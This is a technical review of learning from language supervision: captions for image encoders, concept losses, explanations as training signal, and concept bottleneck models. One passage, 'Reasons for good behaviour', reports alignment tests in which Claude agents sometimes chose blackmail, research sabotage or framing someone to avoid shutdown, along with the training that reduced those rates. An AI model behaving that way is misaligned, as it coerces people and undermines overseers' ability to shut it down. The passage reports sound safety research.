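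Part of the trouble was that people rarely state what a photograph already makes obvious. Santurkar and colleagues estimated that one descriptive COCO pair was worth about five Flickr pairs. When a captioning model rewrote the Flickr titles, CLIP's average rose from 34.7% to 54.8% with one new caption per image and 58.8% with five. Inconsistent wording also lowered scores. Artificial captions that listed every object in a photograph, always by the same name, scored 59.2%, higher than a single human caption. Those that switched between synonyms and left objects out scored 56.6%. With five captions per image, though, human captions scored about two points higher than artificial ones, so people do mention useful things that a list of objects lacks.

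The study tested two simple remedies for noisy captions. Keeping only captions that resembled COCO's raised the average by one to two points, as did having a language model paraphrase each caption several times. Adding image-only training can also help. Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021), in *SLIP*, summed the CLIP and SimCLR losses and reached 72.1% on ImageNet with frozen features, against 66.5% for CLIP and 64.0% for SimCLR. When they retrained the whole network on ImageNet's labels, however, the combination scored about the same as SimCLR alone (82.6% against 82.5%).

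Larger experiments have since undercut Santurkar and colleagues' suggestion that a caption could be worth more than any number of images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and the image-only method DINOv2 on the same two billion web images, then attached a language model to each encoder to answer questions about pictures. CLIP led among smaller models, but the image-only encoders had the higher average from five billion parameters upwards. They still learned some language from the many signs, labels and charts in web images. Training a two-billion-parameter image-only model on just the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents raised its average from 50.8% to 53.7%, above CLIP's 53.0%.

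### What captions change in the features

At a smaller scale, captions still affect which distinctions an encoder learns. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and the image-only method DINO on the same ten million images. Their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly equal (65.8% and 66.4%), but CLIP was well ahead on CUB's birds (52.3% against 43.0%) and on car models (74.7% against 54.1%), and slightly behind on flowers. In the cases where the two encoders differed most on which images were alike, CLIP grouped images by type of object or by writing in the picture, and DINO grouped them by colour and style. CLIP's grouping looks closer to a person's, though image pairs chosen because the encoders differed are a weak test of that.

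Some web captions name the species of bird or the make of car, and such a caption works much like a label. This may help reconcile the bird and car results with the finding that matching images to text blurs fine distinctions. El Banani, Desai and Johnson (2023), in *Learning Visual Representations via Language-Guided Sampling*, noticed that posts in specialised Reddit forums, such as one for bird pictures, had more specific captions than posts in general forums.

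El Banani and colleagues also found that an image encoder can learn from captions without learning to match images to text. They used a text-only model to pair each caption with the most similar other caption, then trained the image encoder to give the two captions' images similar vectors. For example, two images of owls in different poses become a training pair because people described them similarly. This method averaged 78.2% across 15 datasets, compared with 72.9% for CLIP and 68.5% for SimCLR on the same Reddit data. It depends on informative captions, since one like "I found this in the garden" could pair an owl with a tomato.

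Puniani, Sinha and colleagues (2025) did not fully reproduce that advantage in *Impact of Language Guidance*, a replication with a smaller network and about a quarter of the data. Models trained on language-chosen pairs averaged 63.8% over ten datasets, and SimCLR averaged 64.1%. Language guidance still improved results considerably on birds (38.5% against 27.3%) but worsened them on aircraft and several other categories. The language-guided models also overfitted early. Puniani and colleagues attribute much of the difference from the original results to the smaller network's shorter vectors, which have 512 numbers instead of 2,048. Language guidance did not make their saliency maps cover the object better, so the shift of attention that Kibria and Lafond measured may depend on training the encoder to produce detailed captions.

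### Rewarding synonyms in language models

A language model already trains on words, but only on the exact ones that occur. Ordinary training asks it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the text reads "this sticker can be placed here", a model that expected "put" is penalised just as if it had expected "banana". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, replaced the single target with a set T* of words that would fit the context equally well, and called the set a concept:

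concept loss = −log Σ_{t ∈ T*} p(t | preceding text)

If the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, "put" 0.2 and "attached" 0.1, the ordinary loss is 1.61 and the concept loss is 0.69. The total loss for such a word is (1 − λ) times the ordinary loss plus λ times the concept loss. The researchers take the synonyms from the model's 100 most likely next tokens, which they filter by vector similarity or by prompting an instruction-following version of the model.

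Zhang and colleagues gave nine models of one to eight billion parameters a short round of this training. The models' sentence vectors then agreed better with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, and agreement rose with λ. When random sets of words replaced the synonyms, results got worse as λ rose. Giving content words more weight in the ordinary loss produced less agreement than the synonyms did, even when the models predicted text equally well overall. These controls are good evidence that the synonyms themselves brought the representations closer to human judgments. Accuracy rose on science questions but not on commonsense ones, and the models predicted text slightly worse overall than after ordinary training on the same data. When the researchers then trained the models specifically to produce good sentence vectors, the effect of that training overwhelmed the effect of the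 synonyms.

An earlier version of the idea, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), also reported better results on text from unfamiliar domains. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) replaced the sets made anew for each word with a fixed list of 9,061 concepts that different models can share. Concept 1450, for example, includes "safety", "protection" and "security". After a phrase ending in "practice the following sun", a base model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. The next word in the text is "safety", but the concept loss also gives credit for the concept's other words. Across nine models, this method scored higher than ordinary training, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on science questions and by 0.5 to 1.0 on classifying sentiment and similar qualities.

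Zheng and Shani also tried putting the extra weight only on the observed word, which worked about as well on the same tasks. The accuracy gains may therefore come largely from extra training on content words, though the closer match to human similarity ratings in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have another source.

Anyone can read the words in concept 1450 of Zheng and Shani's list. By contrast, the "concepts" in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) are codes that the model learns for itself, with no words attached. But Zheng and Shani's list shapes the model only during training, and the finished model has no unit for concept 1450 that a user could inspect or switch off.

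## Training with explanations of the right answer

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) use "explanation" for what people write when asked why an example has its label. "This is a robin because, of these five species, only the robin has a red belly" is an explanation, since it singles out one property and connects it to the answer. "This bird has a red belly, a brown back and a thin beak" is a description. A description can mention everything visible in a photograph without indicating what makes the bird a robin.

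The boundary between explanations and descriptions is not sharp. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as text that connects a situation, the learner's behaviour and the structure of the task. Telling someone who is baking that turning on the oven heats it up would count as an explanation, but telling them that the oven is silver would not. However, Lampinen and colleagues also count a plain description as an explanation if it names properties that the task depends on, which affects what their results show.

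### Four uses for an explanation

Hase and Bansal start from the standard account of training as a search for the parameters θ that are most probable given the inputs X and the labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ)

A developer can add an explanation to Y as a target, add it to X as an input, or use it to change the prior, p(θ). In practice, this gives the developer four options.

One method is to make the explanation a target, so the network learns to generate it alongside the answer, much as LSL learns to generate captions. This can add information when several rules fit the labels equally well, or when "right" or "wrong" alone is too weak a signal to learn from. However, it had not improved accuracy in the language studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed.

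The second is to give the model explanations as input, which helps if they contain facts that the model doesn't know and can't infer. But someone has to write an explanation for every new case, and people's explanations tend to reveal the label, so an apparent improvement in the model may be due to the person who wrote the explanation. Retrieving explanations of old cases avoids both problems.

Explanations can also provide features for a classifier. The developer writes general statements about the task, such as "married couples go on honeymoons", and a pretrained model computes how each statement relates to a given input. The classifier then learns from those results. The statements add the developer's knowledge of which properties are worth checking.

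A program can also turn an explanation into a rule that labels more data. For example, it can build a test from "the word 'wife' appears between the two names" and run it on thousands of unlabelled sentences. The labels are noisy, and the program can only handle explanations concrete enough to execute. Hase and Bansal class both this use of explanations and L3's search for a sentence as priors.

### Separating the content from the extra text

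Adding explanations to training also adds text, which may help regardless of its content. For example, a network that has more to predict may memorise its training labels more slowly. Comparing training with and without explanations can't show whether the content mattered, so the useful comparisons replace the explanations with something else.

| Replacement for the real explanation | What it preserves |
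|---|---|
| Random words | Length, sometimes vocabulary |
| A real explanation of another example | Length, vocabulary, grammar and style |
| A true statement about this example that has no bearing on the answer | All of these, plus the facts of the example |

If random words work as well as the real explanations, their content didn't matter. If only the last replacement works as well, the network needed true information about the example but not a reason for the answer.

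### The odd one out

Lampinen and colleagues ran several of these controls on agents that learn by trial and error. An agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward for choosing the odd one out. For example, one object might be green and the rest purple, while shapes and textures come in pairs. The agent has to compare all four objects to find the odd one. It sees the whole room from above in the 2D version, but in the 3D version it sees only part of the room at a time and has to remember the rest.

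During training, a program produced two kinds of sentence. When the agent stood next to an object, the first kind listed the object's properties, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chose, the second kind gave the reason for the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent had to predict these sentences from its internal state, and its errors added to the training loss. The agent never received the sentences as input and did not need them after training.

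| Task | Without explanations, % correct | With explanations, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 61.9 | 91.3 |
| Odd one out, 3D | 29.5 | 92.7 |
| Experiments, easy | 24.0 | 96.9 |
| Experiments, hard | 24.6 | 90.5 |

Random guessing would score 25%. The 2D agents trained without explanations learned to use position and, partly, colour, but not shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues made only position and colour relevant, these agents learned as fast as the ones with explanations. The explanations therefore helped the agents learn features they would otherwise have neglected in favour of easier ones.

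### Choosing which feature generalises

In a second experiment, the target object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the reward could not indicate which feature mattered. Lampinen and colleagues gave each group of agents explanations that mentioned only one feature, then tested the agents in rooms where a different object was unique in each feature.

| Feature | Choices by this feature after explanations about it, % | Choices by this feature without explanations, % |
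|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95.5 | 55.4 |
| Shape | 87.5 | 24.2 |
| Texture | 86.2 | 15.4 |

All the groups trained on the same kind of room with the same rule for rewards, so the difference came from the explanations. This is the clearest case of an explanation adding information that the labels lack. It also includes a control, because explanations about shape and texture are equally long and grammatical but led to different behaviour. A developer who knows which feature people would use can steer an agent towards it with explanations about that feature.

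### Learning to experiment

The "experiments" in the results above are a harder task. Each episode has four trials, and the same feature counts in all of them, but the agent doesn't know which feature it is. The first three trials each start with no unique object. The agent has a magic wand that can change the colour, shape or texture of one object per trial, and it earns 1 point if it then picks an object that is unique in the feature that counts. In the fourth trial the wand doesn't work, a different object is unique in each feature, and the right choice earns 10 points.

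On the easy levels, the objects start out alike, so the agent can change one to make it unique and then pick it. On the hard levels, they start in pairs. If two objects are red and two are blue, turning a red one blue leaves the other red one unique, so the agent has to pick an object it did not change. Agents trained without explanations stayed at chance on both the easy and hard levels.

The explanations in this task named the hidden feature, for instance by stating that the dimension was shape, so in training they labeled what the agent had to discover. At test time the agent still had to find the feature from its own rewards, so it had learned to experiment. But a numerical code for the feature might have taught it just as well, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions in a form other than language could likely serve the same purpose.

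Sentences drawn at random from those possible in any room did not help in any experiment that tested them. They had the right vocabulary and grammar, so extra text alone does not explain the gains. When the sentences were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing, the agent learned more slowly on the basic 2D task and did not learn at all on the experiments. Training the agent to reconstruct the image was not enough either, although an image supplies far more information than a sentence. Practice at picking out an object by a named property was also not enough. Giving the agent the explanations as input did not help, and doing so interfered with learning when the agent also had to predict them, presumably because the agent could copy them.

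Whether reasons added anything to descriptions depended on the task. In the 3D task, property sentences, which most people would call descriptions, worked about as well alone as both kinds did together. In the hard experiments, agents that predicted only property sentences learned nothing, while those that predicted only the reasons for rewards made some progress. Each condition had only two to five training runs, but the gaps are large. A more serious limitation is that a program wrote the sentences, so they were always correct and followed fixed templates, while people's explanations are much less regular.

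### Explanations written by people

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs from a standard test of language understanding. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

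There was good reason to expect explanations to help, since they are much harder than labels to produce by a shortcut. A network that sees only the second sentence gets about 67% of labels right, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. When Camburu and colleagues trained such a network to generate explanations, only about 7% were correct.

The main model classified each pair and generated an explanation from the same features. Training minimised a weighted sum of the classification and explanation losses, as in LSL. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy, which was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% without them. The model learned to produce text that sounded relevant, but when it chose the right label, only about 35% of its explanations were correct.

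A second design, a language bottleneck, generated the explanation first and predicted the label from that text alone. Its best version reached 81.71% accuracy, and about 64% of its explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues argue that, in return for the lower accuracy, we can have more trust that a correct label has a correct reason behind it. That trust has limits, because a classifier could recover the label from people's explanations alone 96.83% of the time. Wording such as "just because … doesn't mean …" is enough to signal "neither". In one published example, an explain-first model correctly predicted "contradiction" from an explanation that the researchers scored as entirely wrong.

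Training with explanations slightly improved the sentence vectors. When Camburu and colleagues reused the vectors for ten other tasks, results were significantly better on four and worse on one. As a control, they trained the same network to reproduce its input sentences, and the vectors became worse on six tasks and better on two. Generating text therefore doesn't help in itself, but the control does more than remove the reasons, because copying a sentence also requires the network to keep every detail. Shuffling explanations among sentence pairs with the same label would be a closer test. On two other collections of sentence pairs, explanations raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs.

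### Looking up old explanations

Hase and Bansal tested explanations as input. For a new case x, their system retrieves the explanations e of old cases that seem most relevant and averages the predictions it makes with them:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x)

Here p(e | x) is the relevance of each explanation, which the system also learns to estimate. When predicting a case, the system never uses that case's own explanation.

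They first built an artificial task in which explanations should help. Each input is a row of 20 numbers. The first is an index that determines four other numbers, and the second indicates which two of the four to count and compare. Index 962, for example, goes with 80, 40, 17 and 27. If the second number is 1, the label depends on whether the row contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation lists the index and its four numbers. With 500 indexes and ten training rows for each, a model without explanations got about 62% of labels right, and a model that retrieved explanations got over 98%. Training without explanations on 50,000 rows, ten times as many, raised accuracy only to 87%.

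The gains depended on whether the model could find and interpret the explanations. Without the index in the input, accuracy fell to 54.7%, because nothing connected a new row to the relevant explanation. In another test, Hase and Bansal supplied only the two numbers that determined the label, which a person would expect to be the most helpful explanation. Accuracy stayed around 75%, even when the other two numbers did not predict the label in training, because nothing in the input marked the added numbers as an instruction rather than more of the row.

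On real language tasks, retrieval made no significant difference. Hase and Bansal made nine comparisons across e-SNLI and two datasets for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people or things in a sentence are related. The effects ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points. On TACRED, one of the relation extraction datasets, going from 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples without explanations added 1.28 percentage points.

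They suggest that these tasks failed at least one of six conditions. The explanation has to supply something the model can't easily infer from the input, and the model has to be able to interpret it. The explanation also has to be relevant to other cases and linked to them by an easily computed feature. The classifier and the retrieval system each have to be reasonably good before the other is trained. For example, a pretrained language model probably already encodes the e-SNLI explanation "Not all babies are blonde", and few other pairs depend on it.

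### Explanations as features

In *ExpBERT*, Murty, Koh and Liang (2020) had more success with relation extraction by writing general statements instead of explaining individual examples. They wrote 40 statements for deciding whether two people are married, including the one about honeymoons. A language model already trained to predict whether one sentence implies another converted each statement, paired with the input, into a vector of 768 numbers. They then trained a small classifier on all these vectors.

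The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true relations a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. "Disease" is the task of deciding whether a chemical causes a disease.

| Features | Spouse | Disease | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Random words in place of the explanations | 56.4 | 49.6 | – |
| One probability per explanation | 58.4 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
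| Full vector per explanation | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

Random words in place of the explanations produced a third of the gain on Spouse and none on Disease. Comparing only against a model without explanations would therefore have overstated the value of the explanations' content on Spouse. The rest of the improvement is good evidence that the meaning of the explanations mattered. Each explanation took a minute or less to write, and a model trained with 40 of them and about 2,000 labelled examples matched one trained on 22,000 labelled examples without explanations.

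A single probability that the text supports "they went on a honeymoon" is easy to understand, but using only such probabilities as features lowered scores by 2.6 to 5.1 points (third row of the table). Much of the benefit came from the other numbers, which aren't guaranteed to express only what the sentence means.

The TACRED gain seems to conflict with Hase and Bansal's null result on the same collection, but the two studies used different measures and explanations. Most explanations Hase and Bansal retrieved described word patterns, such as a phrase between two names, whereas Murty and colleagues drew on general knowledge. Murty and colleagues also kept their language model fixed, while Hase and Bansal trained theirs on the task. That training may have left less for explanations to add.

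### Rationales for newer language models

By 2025, developers could have language models write explanations in bulk. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) used such explanations to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Three other models supplied the ratings and the reasons for them. Training on ratings with reasons gave a lower test loss than training on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of six conversation collections and three qualities. The loss covered only the ratings, not the reasons.

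Training on random sequences of words also worked better than training without explanations, provided the sequences shared vocabulary with the real explanations. Explanations of how confident a rating was worked about as well as explanations of the rating itself. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while the others remained stable. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from having more text to predict. Measuring what the reasons contributed would require swapping them between conversations with the same rating.

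Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tested explanations in prompts rather than in training. They showed four language models a few solved examples with explanations before each new question. On classification tasks, the explanations often raised accuracy, and those from another language model were competitive with human ones. The researchers then swapped in explanations from other examples or from a different dataset. The models were only partly robust to this, which suggests that the match between an example and its explanation contributed to the gains. Selecting the explanations that seemed most faithful to a model's own computation helped only slightly on average, and different measures of faithfulness often disagreed.

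### Reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic has applied the idea to how its Claude models behave. In tests for "agentic misalignment," a model works as an autonomous agent in a fictional company and can pursue its goal or avoid being shut down by acting unethically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) averaged the results of three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the unethical option 22% of the time.

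They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which an AI did not take that option. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about an AI's role and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training. The AI still behaved well in every transcript, but it tended to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

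The amount of data does not explain the difference. Both sets contained roughly 30 million tokens, and the results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. But the added instructions also asked for openness and deference to people, so the responses may have differed in tone and in what the AI did instead of misbehaving. A stricter control would keep each response's action and length but replace its reasons with ones from another scenario.

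Another dataset taught the reasons for good behaviour through conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. It can't have simply learned to recognise the test scenarios and refuse. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

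The quality of the advice made a large difference. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate rose to 19%. The rewriting could change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this result shows that the content of the responses matters, but not how much of the effect came from the reasons.

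They also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, whose narration can include a character's motives. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Kutasov and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

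The reasons may work through text the model writes when it acts. In a published example, a model trained on the advice lists its options, rejects blackmail as coercion and accepts being shut down. LSL and the odd-one-out agents used language only to shape their representations, whereas here the model may still use the explanation to reach its decision. Requiring the model to act without written reasoning would show how much of the improvement remains.

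## Building a layer of named concepts for images

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) of Koh and colleagues lets users correct the concepts behind an answer, unlike a network that only learned to predict descriptions. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change the bone spur score and get a new arthritis grade.

### Three ways to train the layer

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes f(g(x)), where the concept model g gives k concept scores for an image x and the label model f predicts the final label from them. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a CBM by resizing one layer to k units. Each training image needs concept labels and a final label.

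In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns the answer from the true concept labels. When the model is in use, f has to work with g's imperfect predictions for the first time. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

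With λ near zero, this is ordinary training, and the units need not match the concepts they are named after. A very large λ amounts to sequential training. At values in between, the label loss can shift the concept scores in whatever direction improves the label prediction.

The knee task has 36,369 x-rays, ten concepts rated by radiologists, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The error reported below for this task is the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

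| Training | Knees, RMSE | Birds, % of species wrong | Birds, % of concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 (read off by a probe) |
| Concepts as a side objective | 0.425 | 16.2 | – |

On knees the bottleneck cost no accuracy. On birds it did, and the most accurate model used the concepts only as a side objective.

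Koh and colleagues also worked out when a bottleneck should help, for a simplified case in which every relation is linear and training examples are plentiful. The bottleneck's excess error (the part that better training could remove), divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where d is the number of input values and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the labels and in the concepts. With a tenth as many concepts as inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the labels, the ratio is at most 0.18. If the concepts are as noisy as the labels, it rises to 0.55. A short list of reliably labelled concepts is the best case.

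### Correcting a concept

Suppose f is a single linear layer that maps three concept scores to totals for three species. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robin photographed in warm light gets 0.3 for red belly, 0.6 for yellow belly and 0.1 for webbed feet. For each species, f multiplies each concept score by the species' weight for that concept and adds the results. The model then converts the totals into probabilities.

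| Species | Weight, red belly | Weight, yellow belly | Weight, webbed feet | Before | Red belly set to 1 | Yellow belly also set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | −2 | −2 | 14% | 91% | 99% |
| Goldfinch | −2 | 4 | −2 | 82% | 8% | under 1% |
| Gull | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |

Before the correction, the robin's total is 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.2 and the goldfinch's is 1.6, so the model predicts "goldfinch". Setting red belly to 1 raises the robin's total to 2.6 and lowers the goldfinch's to 0.2. However, the yellow score is still 0.6, even though the user has just marked the belly as red. Koh and colleagues therefore correct related bird concepts as a group.

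Koh and colleagues simulated the user by copying in the true concept values from the dataset. On knees, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of concepts were corrected, partly because the simulated user picked groups at random. The bird model's concept scores were also unbounded, with no obvious value for "present", so they used the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

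The training method affected how much the model benefited from corrections. The independent model started slightly less accurate than the others but became the most accurate once every knee concept was correct, because its f had learned from true concepts. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after, a problem that accuracy alone doesn't reveal. A linear f also improved less with corrections than a three-layer f with similar accuracy, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. A developer who wants users to correct the model should therefore test corrections when choosing λ and the form of f.

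Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic. Their simulated user never makes a mistake, and the "true" values are majority votes for the whole species, so a correction can supply information that isn't in the photograph.

### Concepts labelled by people

Labelling CUB's attributes took about 3.7 million judgments. Labelling adds less work where an expert has to examine each image anyway, as with medical scans. Errors typically come from labellers who aren't experts, as in CUB. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the raw human labels for all 312 attributes, and it named only 47.38% of the birds correctly. Accuracy was 52.60% with CLIP's similarity scores for the same attributes, and 65.17% with its scores for 312 attributes written by the language model GPT-3. This doesn't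 prove that CLIP labels attributes more accurately than people do, since its scores may also benefit from leakage.

### Lists written by a language model

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the human labels with two pretrained models:

1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories.
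2. Delete phrases over 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name or to each other, and phrases that score low in CLIP even on their best-matching training images.
3. Compute CLIP's similarity between every training image and every remaining phrase. Train a linear layer on the image network's features so that each unit is high where CLIP's score for its phrase is high, and delete units that match poorly on held-out images.
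4. Train the label layer with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 concepts per class.

The process required no human labeling of concepts and took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. It produced 211 concepts for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.31% on CUB and 71.95% on ImageNet, compared with 76.70% and 76.13% for the original networks.

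LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Language in a Bottle*, starts from 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, and a smaller model splits them into phrases. LaBo then picks phrases for each class that score well on two measures. Coverage is high when the chosen phrases resemble all the candidates between them. Discriminability is high when a phrase matches few classes:

D(c) = Σ_y p(y | c) log p(y | c)

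Here p(y | c) is class y's share of phrase c's total similarity to all the classes. A phrase that fits 200 species equally gets −5.3, while one that fits only two equally gets −0.7. CLIP's similarities serve directly as the concept scores, and each class's label weights start out higher for the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that class.

LaBo's accuracy averaged 63.35% across 11 datasets with one training image per class, compared with 51.69% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's features. The two were nearly equal with four images per class (72.08% and 72.33%), and LaBo was slightly behind on the full data (85.72% and 87.38%). Much of LaBo's advantage with one image may come from GPT-3's knowledge of what each class looks like, which the linear classifier didn't have.

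The typical error is a concept that cannot be seen in a photograph. Label-free CBM's lists include "loud music" and "location", and Cagliyan and colleagues found breeding regions among LaBo's bird concepts. GPT-3 can also mistake the subject, as it did when Yang and colleagues asked about the bird of paradise flower and it described birds.

Even a concept that describes a visible feature can get the wrong score. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) found that the concept "orange streaks" was active for a belted kingfisher that had none. They suspect that CLIP matches the text to the image as a whole without locating the part it mentions. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also treats concept labels from CLIP as noisy.

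### Checking that the concept is visible

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) adds an object detector that searches images for whatever a phrase names. For each training photograph, the detector looks for the concepts that a language model listed for that photograph's class and draws a box around each one it finds. VLG-CBM discards boxes below a confidence threshold and drops any concept that never gets a box. The remaining boxes supply yes-or-no labels for training the concept layer. The system also trains on crops of single boxes, with only the boxed concept as the target, which ties each concept's unit more closely to the right part of the image.

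The procedure requires running a detector over the whole training set, and it misses concepts that no bounding box can capture. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that these include context and abstract relations. The labels also partly encode the species, because the detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for its class. A red belly therefore counts as absent on any species whose list omits it, even in a photograph that plainly shows one.

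### Finding units first and naming them afterwards

A list drawn up in advance may contain concepts that the image network can't detect. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's image vector v as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, by minimising

‖reconstruction − v‖² + λ × (sum of the unit activations)

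The second term in the autoencoder's loss keeps most units at zero for any image. Each unit has a dictionary vector, and its name is whichever of the 20,000 most common English words has the CLIP text vector closest to that dictionary vector. A sparse linear classifier then takes the named units as input. The autoencoder needs no labels, and Rao and colleagues reused the same concept layer for four datasets.

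The typical error here is a poor name. People judged some units to have no common theme. These tended to be furthest from any word, so the distance can help a developer decide which units to drop. Other units had a consistent theme, but the vocabulary lacked a suitable word for it. For example, two units for different kinds of bridge were both named "bridge". With "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" in the vocabulary, each got its own name, and with "bridge" removed they were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities that have such bridges.

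Rao and colleagues also show an intervention that corrects the whole model at once. They trained the model on photographs in which land birds always appeared over land and water birds over water, then kept only the concepts related to birds. On test photographs with the backgrounds swapped, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for land birds and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds.

### Whether the words matter

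A model can classify well with concepts whose names have nothing to do with the task. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, examined a method that has no trained concept layer. It adds GPT-3's descriptors to each class name to make captions such as "a waffle, which has a round shape", then picks the class whose captions are on average most similar to the image. Over eight datasets, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 57.34% to 58.56%. Their own version, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptors with random words ("foot loud") or characters and scored 58.57%. Most of the gain evidently came from averaging over many captions.

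The descriptors' content still had some effect. Giving each class another class's descriptors lowered accuracy to 55.03%, and adding GPT-3's descriptors to WaffleCLIP's random ones helped. Simply naming the broad category, such as "food", gave 58.96%. Every caption also contained the class name, which presumably accounted for most of the accuracy. Concept lists for CBMs leave class names out, so they need to be tested separately.

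Yan and colleagues ran one on CUB. With 512 concepts, random strings of one to five English words classified the birds as well as GPT-3's attributes, and 256 did nearly as well. With 64, their accuracy fell sharply. The reason is a matter of algebra. CLIP represents an image as a vector v of d numbers (512 in this case), and each concept score is v's similarity to one text vector. Leaving out some rescaling, the scores are s = Tv, where each row of T is a concept, and a linear label layer W computes

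Ws = (WT)v

If T has d independent rows, it has an inverse, and W = UT⁻¹ reproduces any linear classifier U on the original features. Random words usually give independent rows. The concept layer then only rewrites the image vector in other coordinates, so naming the concepts doesn't limit what the classifier can use.

Srivastava and colleagues proved what happens with fewer concepts. For k random directions, the expected squared error in imitating a classifier with weights w is at most

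V (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where V is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d.

The number of concepts needed before their wording stops mattering depends on the task. Wang and Paschke compared equal numbers of random and meaningful concepts on the same CLIP features. On CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes, 60 random phrases reached 89.20% and 60 LaBo concepts reached 90.93%. On CUB, 400 random phrases reached 52.23% and 400 LaBo concepts reached 65.13%, so meaningful wording clearly helped there. This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' result for birds, but the studies used different phrases and training schedules, and either could explain the discrepancy.

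Tapli and colleagues trained a linear concept bottleneck model (CBM) on terms from Roman law, and it still reached over 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their system, CBM-Suite, adds a non-linear step inside the model so that its two layers no longer act as a single linear layer. With this step, using irrelevant concepts lowers accuracy by about 25 points.

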